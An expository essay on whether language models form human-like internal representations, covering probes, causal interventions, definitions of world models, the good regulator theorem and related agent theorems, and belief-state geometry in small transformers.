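# Why language models may develop human-like representations of minds, code and physics

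## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. During pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its weights so that the tokens that actually came next would have received higher probabilities. This lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(next token) over the text. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to turn the predictor into an assistant or an agent. Neither procedure specifies any internal model of beliefs, programs or gravity. Some researchers nonetheless argue that a network trained this way will come to represent such things internally, perhaps in much the way people do.

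Most readers would complete this sentence with "safe": "Nadia started the backup script and went to lunch; before it finished, the laptop fell off the desk and broke, and she thinks her files are". To choose that word, they need to know roughly what a fall does to a laptop, that an unfinished backup protects little, and that Nadia was out of the room. If she had stayed at her desk, "lost" would be the better guess, although the files would be in the same condition.

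Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it back. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. A step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "are" can hold information about Nadia, the script and the fall.

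A representation is a pattern in this activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. The simplest kind is a direction. If h is the vector and w is a fixed direction, the product w·h might be high when Nadia believes her files are safe and low when she doesn't. The linear representation hypothesis, summarised in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is that concepts in general form linear subspaces, meaning one direction or a few taken together. Other information might need a different shape, such as a ring for the hours of a clock, which fit less naturally on a line.

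### Three pressures

The first reason to expect such representations is that people with beliefs write text, programs print some of it, and much of it describes physical events. A model that tracks these causes of text should predict unfamiliar sentences better than one that has only learned which words go together.

Language models may also develop these representations because they need to control outcomes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. An agent rescuing Nadia's files has to choose commands based on what they will do to the disk.

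The last pressure is self-prediction. A model that works over many steps receives its own earlier output as input, and whether its plan succeeds depends partly on what it will do later.

These tendencies can be too weak to matter. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, describes an artificial environment in which a hidden coefficient governed each episode. A model could in principle work out the coefficient from its input, but doing so would have reduced the next-token loss by only about 0.3%, and a model trained only on next-token prediction did not pick it up. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient, keeping the model family, data and number of training steps the same, the model did pick it up. The analysis is exploratory and covers one environment, but it suggests that a network may not represent facts that seldom change the next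 word, even when it has the capacity to do so.

### Three claims, and four senses of "human-like"

The weakest claim is that a model represents some thing X at all. Two separate claims are that different models represent X in similar ways, and that their representation is human-like. Two networks might both track Nadia's belief but represent it in unrelated ways. A family of networks might also represent it in the same way as one another, but differently from any human.

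"Human-like" needs splitting further, because it can refer to content, geometry, algorithm or errors.

Sameness of content means that the model draws the same distinctions people do, such as the one between what Nadia believes about her files and what has happened to them. Researchers can guess wrong about which distinctions a model draws. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that researchers could read the state of the board linearly from the model's activity only once they coded the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

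Having the same geometry means that items people find similar lie close together in the model's representations. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which the representations of colour terms in models trained only on text corresponded to human colour perception.

A much stronger claim is that the network uses the same algorithm as people, meaning that it goes through the same steps. For minds, we don't know the human steps well enough to make the comparison, because psychologists still disagree about how people work out what others believe.

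A model makes the same errors as people if it fails where they fail, and about as badly. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. People also rely on expectation, which is why they miss typos in predictable sentences, but van Duijn and colleagues think a gap this large is inconsistent with a robust understanding of the task.

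A pocket calculator and a ten-year-old both get 7 × 8 right, but they use different methods and make different kinds of mistakes. Similarity in answers, methods or mistakes is therefore weak evidence of similarity in the other two.

### What probes, interventions and similarity scores can show

Predicting "safe" correctly proves little by itself, because the model may have seen a nearly identical story, or "thinks her files are safe" may be a common phrase. Researchers therefore look at the model's internal states, and what they look for depends on what they mean by a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. They argue that carrying information is not enough, because it doesn't account for error. A person wearing prism glasses that flip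 the image reaches the wrong way, yet activity in their visual system carries as much information about the scene as before. If representing something only meant carrying information about it, nothing would have been misrepresented. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly requires a representation to carry information, be used, and be capable of being wrong.

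A **probe** is a small classifier or regression that reads a quantity from a network's activity. In the running example, a researcher would write thousands of stories like Nadia's, label each by what the character believes, record the vector h at some layer, and fit w and b so that w·h + b separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new stories, the vector contains the information in a form that a simple computation can extract.

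A probe can score well by memorising word identities rather than by using what the model represents, so researchers also fit it to random labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

The more serious worry is that the model never uses what the probe finds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. Probes recovered how deeply the brackets were nested, yet removing the corresponding directions hardly affected performance. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. The model may still make some use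 of what the probes found, because further tests indicated that attention uses the depth and distance directions to select the link.

Probes can also fail to detect information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the image patches containing objects, but swapping those patches between images changed the model's answer. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but swapping the patches had no effect on the answer.

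An **intervention** changes the model's activity to test whether the model uses the information in it. For example, we could run the version where Nadia stays at her desk, copy part of its vector into the version where she goes to lunch, and see whether the answer changes from "safe" to "lost". If it does, something in the copied part affects the answer.

However, the edited state may be one the network never enters by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural vectors of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at distance r√2 from its centre. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. It is misleading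 if the unnatural state activates a pathway that ordinary text never activates, and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily that can happen by planting such pathways, all inactive on the ordinary test prompts, in four language models. They then ran distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the model's activity that produces the desired answer when swapped. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of the search's successes ran mainly through the planted pathway for three of the four kinds of pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on activity outside its normal range, but the figure was about 30% for one restricted form of the search on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. The low figures are reassuring but not conclusive, because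 the check misses pathways in which every unit stays within its usual range.

To compare two systems, a researcher can give both the same hundred sentences, measure the distance between each system's representations of every pair of sentences, and correlate the two sets of distances. A high correlation shows that the systems arrange those sentences similarly, but neither a high nor a low correlation shows whether they compute in the same way.

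For networks with two linear layers, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove the point about low scores in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the activity between the layers but not the output. They also found weights that solved a task perfectly while the internal representations of its items, plotted as points, traced the outline of an elephant.

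High similarity scores can also hide differences. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, pushed the units of a digit classifier to specialise in single digits. A standard similarity score barely changed (0.961, against 0.958 for ordinary networks), while their own measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also performed worse on blurred images.

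### What counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" means different things in different fields. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines its core sense as rules for predicting the next state from the current state and an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, ask only whether a network represents the state of some domain, and leave actions to later work.

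In their definition, a process of observation α turns the world W into the network's input X. Split the network at some layer, so that f₁ takes X to internal activity Z and f₂ takes Z to the output Y. The activity contains a world model M if a simple function g reads M from Z and the result agrees with a simple description φ of the world:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for each state w of the world.

For g, "simple" usually means linear. Without that limit, g could do all the computation itself, and every network would qualify. The conditions so far are roughly those for a successful probe. The further terms in the table exclude trivial cases or narrow the claim.

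| Term | Requirement | In the Nadia sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function reads M from the input | Spotting the word "lunch" must not be enough to recover her belief |
| Emergent | No simple function reads M from the output | At the last token the prediction "safe" gives her belief away, so a fair test reads it earlier |
| Causal | M predicts some varying aspect of the output, also when a researcher changes it | Switching the belief turns "safe" into "lost" |
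| Local | The relation holds for a stated subset of situations | Perhaps only for stories in which someone leaves the room |

The "learned" condition can exclude structure that is already present in simple word statistics. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of countries and their capitals. Other researchers have read the coordinates of cities from a language model's activity, but Li and colleagues hold that more work would be needed to show that this map was learned.

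Clear causal evidence comes from a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and fixing it at zero produced negative continuations, while fixing it at one produced positive ones. A failed intervention is harder to interpret in a transformer, because several layers may read and rewrite the same information, so changing one layer may not be enough to change the output.

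On this definition, perfect performance doesn't prove that a network has a world model. A lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position without containing a model of the game. A network that has a world model may also use other methods, as Othello-GPT does when it relies on brittle rules of thumb. Van Duijn and colleagues define a stronger sense of the term, in which the model must be coherent, be causally used and support generalisation to new situations. A network whose state contains the right variable may still not meet this standard because, as Vakalis points out, it can update that state incorrectly. For example, it might represent that Nadia's laptop is broken but still predict that the script finished.

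### Inherited similarity and independent convergence

If a model is human-like in one of the four senses, it may have learned the similarity from data that people made, which is called inherited similarity. The similarity may also be independent convergence, which arises without human data because the task or the world favours the same solution. Whether a model that inherits people's conclusions would also inherit their ways of thinking is a separate question.

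The colour result is consistent with both explanations. The models never saw a colour, but the people who wrote their training text did, and what those people saw shaped how they used colour words. A better test would be to train a network on measurements of reflected light, with no human labels. If the same geometry appeared, that would show that human data isn't needed to produce it. Inheritance would be the better explanation if the geometry appeared only in networks trained on human text.

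When human data can't be removed from training, a model's errors can still provide some evidence. If a model repeats a mistake that people make because of history or habit, and the mistake doesn't help with the task, that suggests the model inherited it from human data. Mistakes caused by limited memory or scarce examples are less informative, because any learner under the same limits might make them.

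Human data can even make it harder for a model to learn coherent representations. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a comparison in which an Othello model trained on randomly generated games passed tests of whether it represented the game coherently, while one trained on human championship games did not. They attribute this to coverage, since random play probably reaches far more of the possible positions than expert play does. A model can therefore learn at least the structure of the board without data from human players.

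Beliefs are harder to test than boards or colours because a researcher cannot simply leave out the human authors. Text about what someone thinks comes from people, or from models that learned from people. The nearest substitute would be artificial agents that have to anticipate one another in a simulated world and have never been exposed to human language. If they came to separate what another agent believes from what is true, as readers do for Nadia, they could not have picked up that distinction from human language.

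## Must a system that controls its surroundings contain a model of them?

People who argue that intelligent systems need internal models often cite a theorem from cybernetics about regulators. A regulator keeps another system within desired limits, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Their abstract extends the claim to the living brain, which would have to learn by forming models of its environment. According to *good regulator theorem* (2021), a short note on reinforcement learning, people in AI usually take the result as a strong argument that model-based methods are necessary.

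The theorem's proof establishes much less than its title suggests. If the title were accurate, any AI agent that controls its surroundings well would contain a model of them. Later theorems with stronger assumptions come closer to proving this.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, a regulator responds to the state S of a system by choosing an action R, and the outcome Z depends on both. The regulator does well if Z varies as little as possible. The measure of variation is entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

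Suppose the weather raises a room's temperature by two degrees, lowers it by two, or leaves it alone, and the regulator can add or remove two degrees or do nothing. If the regulator always cancels the weather's effect, the temperature never changes and the entropy of the outcome is zero. Suppose instead that in one kind of weather it tosses a coin to choose between two actions. If the actions lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common. If they lead to the same outcome, the coin toss adds complexity without lowering the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes one fixed action in each state, so its action R is a deterministic function of the state S.

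Conant and Ashby counted this function as a model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it can be constant. If the room is so well insulated that the weather never affects it, the best regulator does nothing in every state. The function would then count as a model of the weather even though its output is the same in all weather.

A function that varies with S may still involve no modelling in the ordinary sense. A spring pushes back in proportion to how far it is compressed, without calculating the distance. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) makes a similar objection, that such a regulator need not reconstruct the values of the system's variables internally. It repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck, a limit on how much the regulator can carry forward from its observations. A student who can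 take one page of notes into an exam, without knowing the questions, has to write down whatever would help with most of them. Under suitable conditions, a regulator in a similar position has to build a model.

### The thermostat and the internal model principle

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds directly to the state of the system. A thermostat measures only the room's temperature, which its own earlier heating has affected. Commenters on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* disagree about whether the theorem covers such feedback loops. Control theory has a separate result for feedback loops, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes this principle as a formal version, for linear control, of the idea that regulation requires a model.

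Suppose a room loses heat through a draught at a constant but unknown rate d. The error e is the target temperature minus the actual one, and the heating power u is measured in units that make the temperature rise at the rate u − d. The simplest controller heats in proportion to the error, so u = Ke for some positive constant K. The temperature settles when u = d, which leaves the room permanently too cold by e = d/K, because the heater would switch off if the error reached zero.

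A better controller also stores a number z, which grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm. It sets u = Ke + z, and z changes at the rate ce for some positive constant c. The system can settle only when z stops changing, which requires e = 0. At that point z = d, so the controller has stored the strength of the draught without ever measuring it.

In general, a controller that removes the error completely, even if the equipment's properties drift a little, must contain a copy of the rule by which the disturbance changes. A constant draught follows the rule "stay the same", and so does z when there is no error. If the draught rose and fell every 24 hours, the controller would need a component that could oscillate with that period.

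This is a real internal model, but a very small one. It includes the rule for how the draught changes and the draught's current strength, but nothing about windows or weather. It is also necessary only for perfect regulation. A cheap thermostat that lets the temperature vary between 20 and 22 degrees has no stored z, and it works well enough for most people.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

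Even the cheap thermostat has a model in the sense proposed by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

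Suppose the good set is any temperature from 19 to 25 degrees. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one if it is off. The thermostat then switches the heater off at 22 or above, switches it on at 20 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 20 with the heater on, it warms to 21 and then to 22, where the heater switches off. It then cools to 21 and then to 20, where the heater switches on again. The system keeps cycling through these four states (on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21), all within the good set, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

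An observer can read beliefs from this group by listing the temperatures that occur with each setting. "On" stands for the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" for the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs also update sensibly. If the heater is on and the room is at 20 or 21, it will be at 21 or 22 a minute later. If the thermostat then reads 22, that rules out 21, and it switches to "off", whose belief includes 22. Because "off" also allows 21, the thermostat has lost some information, but the definition permits this.

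Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its surroundings. Even a doorstop can be interpreted this way. Because it has only one state, it is assigned a single, unchanging belief that things are in the acceptable range. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with each new clue. They don't yet offer a way to measure how far a given system's model is from trivial.

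An observer who chose a different good set, or a different closed group inside it, would attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. The thermostat itself contains only a switch. The theorem guarantees that a description in terms of beliefs will fit, but it doesn't show that the system stores a model in a form that a probe could find, or that anything beyond the system's ordinary workings makes the description true.

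### Reading a model from an agent's choices

We can draw much stronger conclusions about an agent that can pursue many goals than about a thermostat, which has only one, because using the same surroundings for different purposes requires knowing more about how they behave. Richens and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of P, with bounded error, for every combination of state, action and next state. It describes how the environment changes, not its present state. The agent sees the full state, the rules stay fixed, and every state can be reached from every other.

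A goal is an instruction such as "eventually reach this state" or "reach that state on the next step". A goal can also chain several instructions together, and the number of steps in the chain is its depth, n. Alternatives can be joined by "or". The agent is a policy, a function that takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

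The proof has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose an agent is recovering files from Nadia's broken laptop, and each attempt to read one damaged block succeeds with probability 0.3. Its goal is either to do A first and then get at most k successful reads in ten attempts, or to do B first and then get more than k, where A and B are any two different actions. The agent must choose between A and B before it attempts any reads.

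For k = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of more is 62%, so a perfect agent starts with B. For k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it starts with A. The switch occurs at the median number of successes, which is 3. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 0.25, not far from the true 0.3. An imperfect agent might switch a little too early or too late, but δ limits the error. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers all the rules of change.

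Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for returning to the damaged block and trying to read it and one for the result. With the opening choice of A or B, ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, a depth of 11 (five attempts) gives an error limit of √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so an estimate of 0.3 would be within the limit. At a depth of 101 (fifty attempts), the limit is about 0.07. The table gives the limits for this agent and for one that fails far more often.

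| Largest possible error when P = 0.5 | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.71 (uninformative) | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent can therefore reveal an accurate model even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, as long as it maintains that rate on very long goals.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a command has a 1% chance of wiping the disk, then at δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the permitted error is about 1.5 percentage points. This is larger than the risk, so an agent could meet the competence condition while treating the accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited goals or imperfect performance need not learn such transitions.

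Their experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and extracted a model from each with a simplified version of the procedure. Deeper goals can reveal more precisely what an agent has learned but can't add to it, so they reduced the error less for agents with little training. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For those trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155.

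The method worked well even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. This is encouraging for using it on realistic agents, which will also fail on some goals. However, the agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit set of transition probabilities and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that is known to be there. For agents without an explicit model, the argument depends on the theorem.

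### What short-sighted agents can do without

Richens and colleagues also prove that some agents need no such model. Their Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, which only pursue goals that succeed or fail at the next state. Nobody can infer anything about the probabilities from the choices of even a perfect myopic agent.

A myopic agent may need to know which action is better, but it never needs to know how good either one is. Suppose Nadia's disk could be connected with either of two cables that work equally often. Either choice is optimal whether the cables always work or never work, so we can't tell which is true from the agent's choice of the first cable. On longer tasks, an agent would need to know how often the cable works, because it might have to decide whether to try it five more times or give up and send the disk to a specialist.

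The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge from loops of perception and action without internal representations. He is right about much everyday competence. For example, an agent doesn't have to remember which files are in a folder if it can list them again. But listing the files won't show what a repair command would do to them, and running the command to find out could destroy them. The theorem applies to agents that have to choose well before they have seen the consequences. An agent that can experiment freely and undo its mistakes may need less of a model.

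Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. How surprising that is depends on what "contain" means. Their proof shows that the agent's policy determines the model, so anyone who could ask the agent enough questions could work the model out. In this sense, an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would also contain a model. The definition by Li and colleagues from the previous section instead requires that a simple function can read the model from the network's activity. A network computes its policy from its activations, so the information must be somewhere in them, but it could be in a form that no simple probe would detect. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

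### Average performance and hidden states

Two of these assumptions are hard to accept for realistic agents. Such agents seldom see the full state of their surroundings, and nobody could show that they perform acceptably on every goal of a given depth. Nayebi replaces the second assumption with good average performance on a specified set of tasks, and also allows agents to choose at random, as language models usually do when generating text.

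His basic tool is a bet on whether an event will happen. Let p be the event's probability, m its distance from one half, and w the probability that the agent bets on the less likely side. Its shortfall compared with a perfect bettor is then

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For an event with p = 0.9, a shortfall of 0.05 means the agent bets the wrong way about 6% of the time. For p = 0.55, the same shortfall allows it to be wrong more than a quarter of the time, because such mistakes barely lower its average performance. We can therefore infer from good average performance that an agent gets the clear cases right, but we can infer much less about the close ones.

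If the agent sees the full state, good average performance is again enough to recover the transition probabilities approximately. Part of Nayebi's error bound shrinks as goals get longer, but another part is proportional to the average shortfall and doesn't shrink. Long goals therefore can't compensate for frequent failure, although they can when the failure rate is limited on every goal.

When part of the state is hidden, the agent has to rely on memory. Suppose the rescue agent sees the same prompt in two situations. In one, Nadia's backup finished before the laptop fell, and restoring it has a 90% chance of working. In the other, the backup stopped halfway, and the chance is 10%. If the agent's memory is also identical in both, it must bet the same way in both, and its average shortfall will be at least 0.44 whatever mixture of bets it chooses. To do better, it has to remember something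 that distinguishes the two situations.

This part of Nayebi's work most resembles a requirement to represent the state of the world. When the tasks include confident bets with opposite answers in two situations, the agent's memory must differ between them. The agent doesn't have to remember anything else about the situations, or remember the difference as a fact about backups.

A simple bet also shows only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than one half. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which an event has different probabilities, both above one half, yet perfect agents place the same bets in each. He therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 65% lottery, but not to a 75% one, treats the event as between 65% and 75% likely. With ten such lotteries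 and an average shortfall of 0.01, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2 × 0.01 + 1/400 = 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

However well an agent performs, knowing the effects of its actions doesn't settle counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened otherwise. Nayebi shows this with an example of the following form. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of a disk's two cables work. On one disk, both cables work if the coin lands heads, and neither works if it lands tails. On another, the first cable works on heads and the second on tails. Each cable works half the time on either disk, so an agent can control both disks equally well without telling them apart. But if the first cable has just worked, the second would also have worked on the first disk and would have failed on the other. People often ask counterfactual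 questions, such as whether the files would have survived if Nadia had stayed at her desk.

### Does competence require something like emotion?

Nayebi also argues, more speculatively, that tasks with changing background conditions, which he calls regimes, favour persistent internal variables "resembling functional primitives of emotion". If the same confident bet is right in one regime and wrong in another, an agent that performs well in both must distinguish the two regimes in its memory.

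For an agent working on computers, one regime might be a disposable test machine and another a live server that customers depend on. Deleting a folder is harmless on the test machine, which restores itself every night, but disastrous on the live server. An agent that handles both well has to keep track of which one it is on. It may also appear more cautious on the live server, which could look a little like anxiety.

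The mathematics supports Nayebi's claim about memory but little of his comparison with emotion. He likens the variables to bodily and emotional states that influence behaviour, attention and learning across many tasks. However, an agent could satisfy his result by keeping a separate note for each task, or by remembering its entire history word for word, without any shared variable that has widespread effects. Nothing in the proof requires either regime to be good or bad for the agent. The same reasoning would apply to two file formats if the format reversed a confident bet, although remembering a file format does not resemble fear.

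Nayebi says his point is structural and doesn't commit him to any theory of emotion or subjective experience. It is worth testing as a hypothesis. Researchers could look for one internal state that persists across unrelated tasks and check whether changing it makes an agent more or less cautious in all of them. The theorem alone doesn't provide evidence of an emotion-like mechanism, but a positive result would.

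### From predicting text to acting on a computer

None of these theorems applies directly to pretraining, because a model in pretraining controls nothing. If it predicts "lost" where the author wrote "safe", the training text continues unchanged, so the model has no outcome to keep within limits. Any pressure to track what Nadia believes, or what happened to her laptop, must come from the need to predict the text, which the next section covers.

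Post-training gradually turns the predictor into a controller. When developers train a model on examples of good replies, it is still predicting text, though from a narrower group of authors. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply y, a person or a program gives it a score r, and training makes the reply more likely if the score was above average and less likely if it was below. In the simplest version, the weights move in proportion to (r − b)∇log p(y), where b is the average score and ∇log p(y) is the direction of change that most increases the probability of the reply. The model's behaviour now affects the data it learns from, and training selects for behaviour that brings about a particular result.

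Training on single replies is still close to the myopic case. A reply contains many tokens, but each one only lengthens the text, and nothing uncertain happens until the reply is scored. A model could do well by learning which replies score higher, without learning how likely any particular reaction is. This kind of training might improve its representation of the people who score it, but Theorem 2 gives no reason to think it must.

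Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a much better match. The model receives an instruction and writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the model's input before it writes the next command. To rescue Nadia's files, it might need to connect the disk read-only, copy whatever is readable, and only then attempt a repair, because starting with the repair may destroy the files. A model that reliably gets such sequences right on unfamiliar machines must in some way distinguish the effects of these commands before they run.

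Even so, the match with the theorem's assumptions is incomplete.

| Assumption in Richens and colleagues | A language model working on a computer |
|---|---|
| The goal is an input to the policy | Holds, since the instruction is in the prompt |
| The agent sees the full state | Fails, since it sees only the output of its commands |
| The agent never chooses at random | Usually fails |
| Every state is reachable from every other | Fails, since some deletions are permanent |
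| The rules of change stay fixed | Holds only roughly, since software and other users change |
| The failure rate has a limit on the either-or goals | Unknown |

Nayebi's results for hidden states do not need the second, third and fourth assumptions, so the last assumption leaves the most serious gap. No ordinary software task requires an agent to get at most three successful reads out of ten. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough to prove their result, but leave it to future work to identify them. Until someone does, a language model's success on long tasks is good informal evidence that it has learned how its surroundings respond, but not a proof.

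Nayebi suggests that his lottery bets might be a practical way to test frontier agents directly. A researcher could stop an agent before it runs a command and offer it a choice between betting on the command's success and entering a lottery. But a language model's answers about a command may differ from its behavior when it has to use the command, so the bets would need to have consequences within the task, as they do in the theorems.

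Even a successful test wouldn't show where a language model got its model of its surroundings. It could have learned most of it in pretraining, since people have written a great deal about what commands do to disks. The theorems don't settle this either, because they concern only the finished policy. To find out what reinforcement learning added, researchers could test the same language model before and after it, using actions whose effects people seldom describe in writing.

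The theorems also leave most of the question of human-likeness open. They bear mainly on content, one of the four senses in the previous section, because an agent has to draw the distinctions that its tasks test. To repair disks, for example, a model and a technician both need to tell a failing drive from a healthy one. But two networks that make identical choices yield the same extracted model, even if one stores it in an orderly way and the other scatters it across thousands of units. The proofs therefore don't constrain geometry or algorithm. They also allow mistakes about rare events that a technician who once lost a customer's data would probably avoid.

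## What must a system that only predicts text keep track of?

The theorems about regulators and agents don't cover pretraining, but a good predictor may still have to track things the text never states, such as what Nadia believes about her files. It has to infer them from clues and revise its conclusions as more arrive. When we know the process that generates a text, we can calculate exactly what the best possible predictor would infer and look for the same quantities inside a trained network.

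### Following a hidden state by hand

Suppose Nadia is in either a good mood or a bad mood, and every hour she sends a one-letter message. She sends "x" with probability 0.8 when her mood is good and 0.2 when it is bad, and otherwise sends "y". From one hour to the next, her mood stays the same with probability 0.9. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and affects the symbols an observer sees.

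An observer who sees only the letters starts by giving a good mood a probability of 0.5. After one "x", Bayes' rule raises it to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Her mood may change before the next letter, which lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second letter is also "x", it becomes

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92.

These probabilities are the observer's belief state. They contain everything in the past letters that helps to predict future ones. The order of the letters matters, so counting them would not be enough. The probability of a good mood is 0.42 after "x" then "y", but 0.58 after "y" then "x". However many times Nadia sends "x", the probability of a good mood never rises above about 0.96, because her mood may have just changed.

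For any number of states, we can write the belief as a row of probabilities η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The update is then

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. For Nadia, the table for "x" has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). One update takes (0.5, 0.5) straight to (0.74, 0.26), because it combines the clue and the possible change of mood.

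If p is the probability that Nadia is in a good mood when she writes, the chance of "x" is 0.2 + 0.6p. If a system always gives the right chance of "x", its prediction therefore also determines p, whether or not anyone designed it to track moods. But here we could calculate p from the system's output without looking inside. A harder test would use a process in which different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token.

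### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on processes of this kind. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about which state the process is in can be represented as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre gives all three the same probability. Each letter moves the point according to its own update rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly produces a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself, so the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal.

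The theory therefore predicts an intricate fractal that would be unlikely to appear by accident. To look for it, Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear regression to predict its three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream. The regression's predictions closely resembled the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression wasn't imposing the shape on unrelated activity.

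In Mess3, though, beliefs that are far apart also give different predictions for the next letter. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-bit prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). This suggests that the network represented differences between beliefs even when they didn't affect the next-bit prediction.

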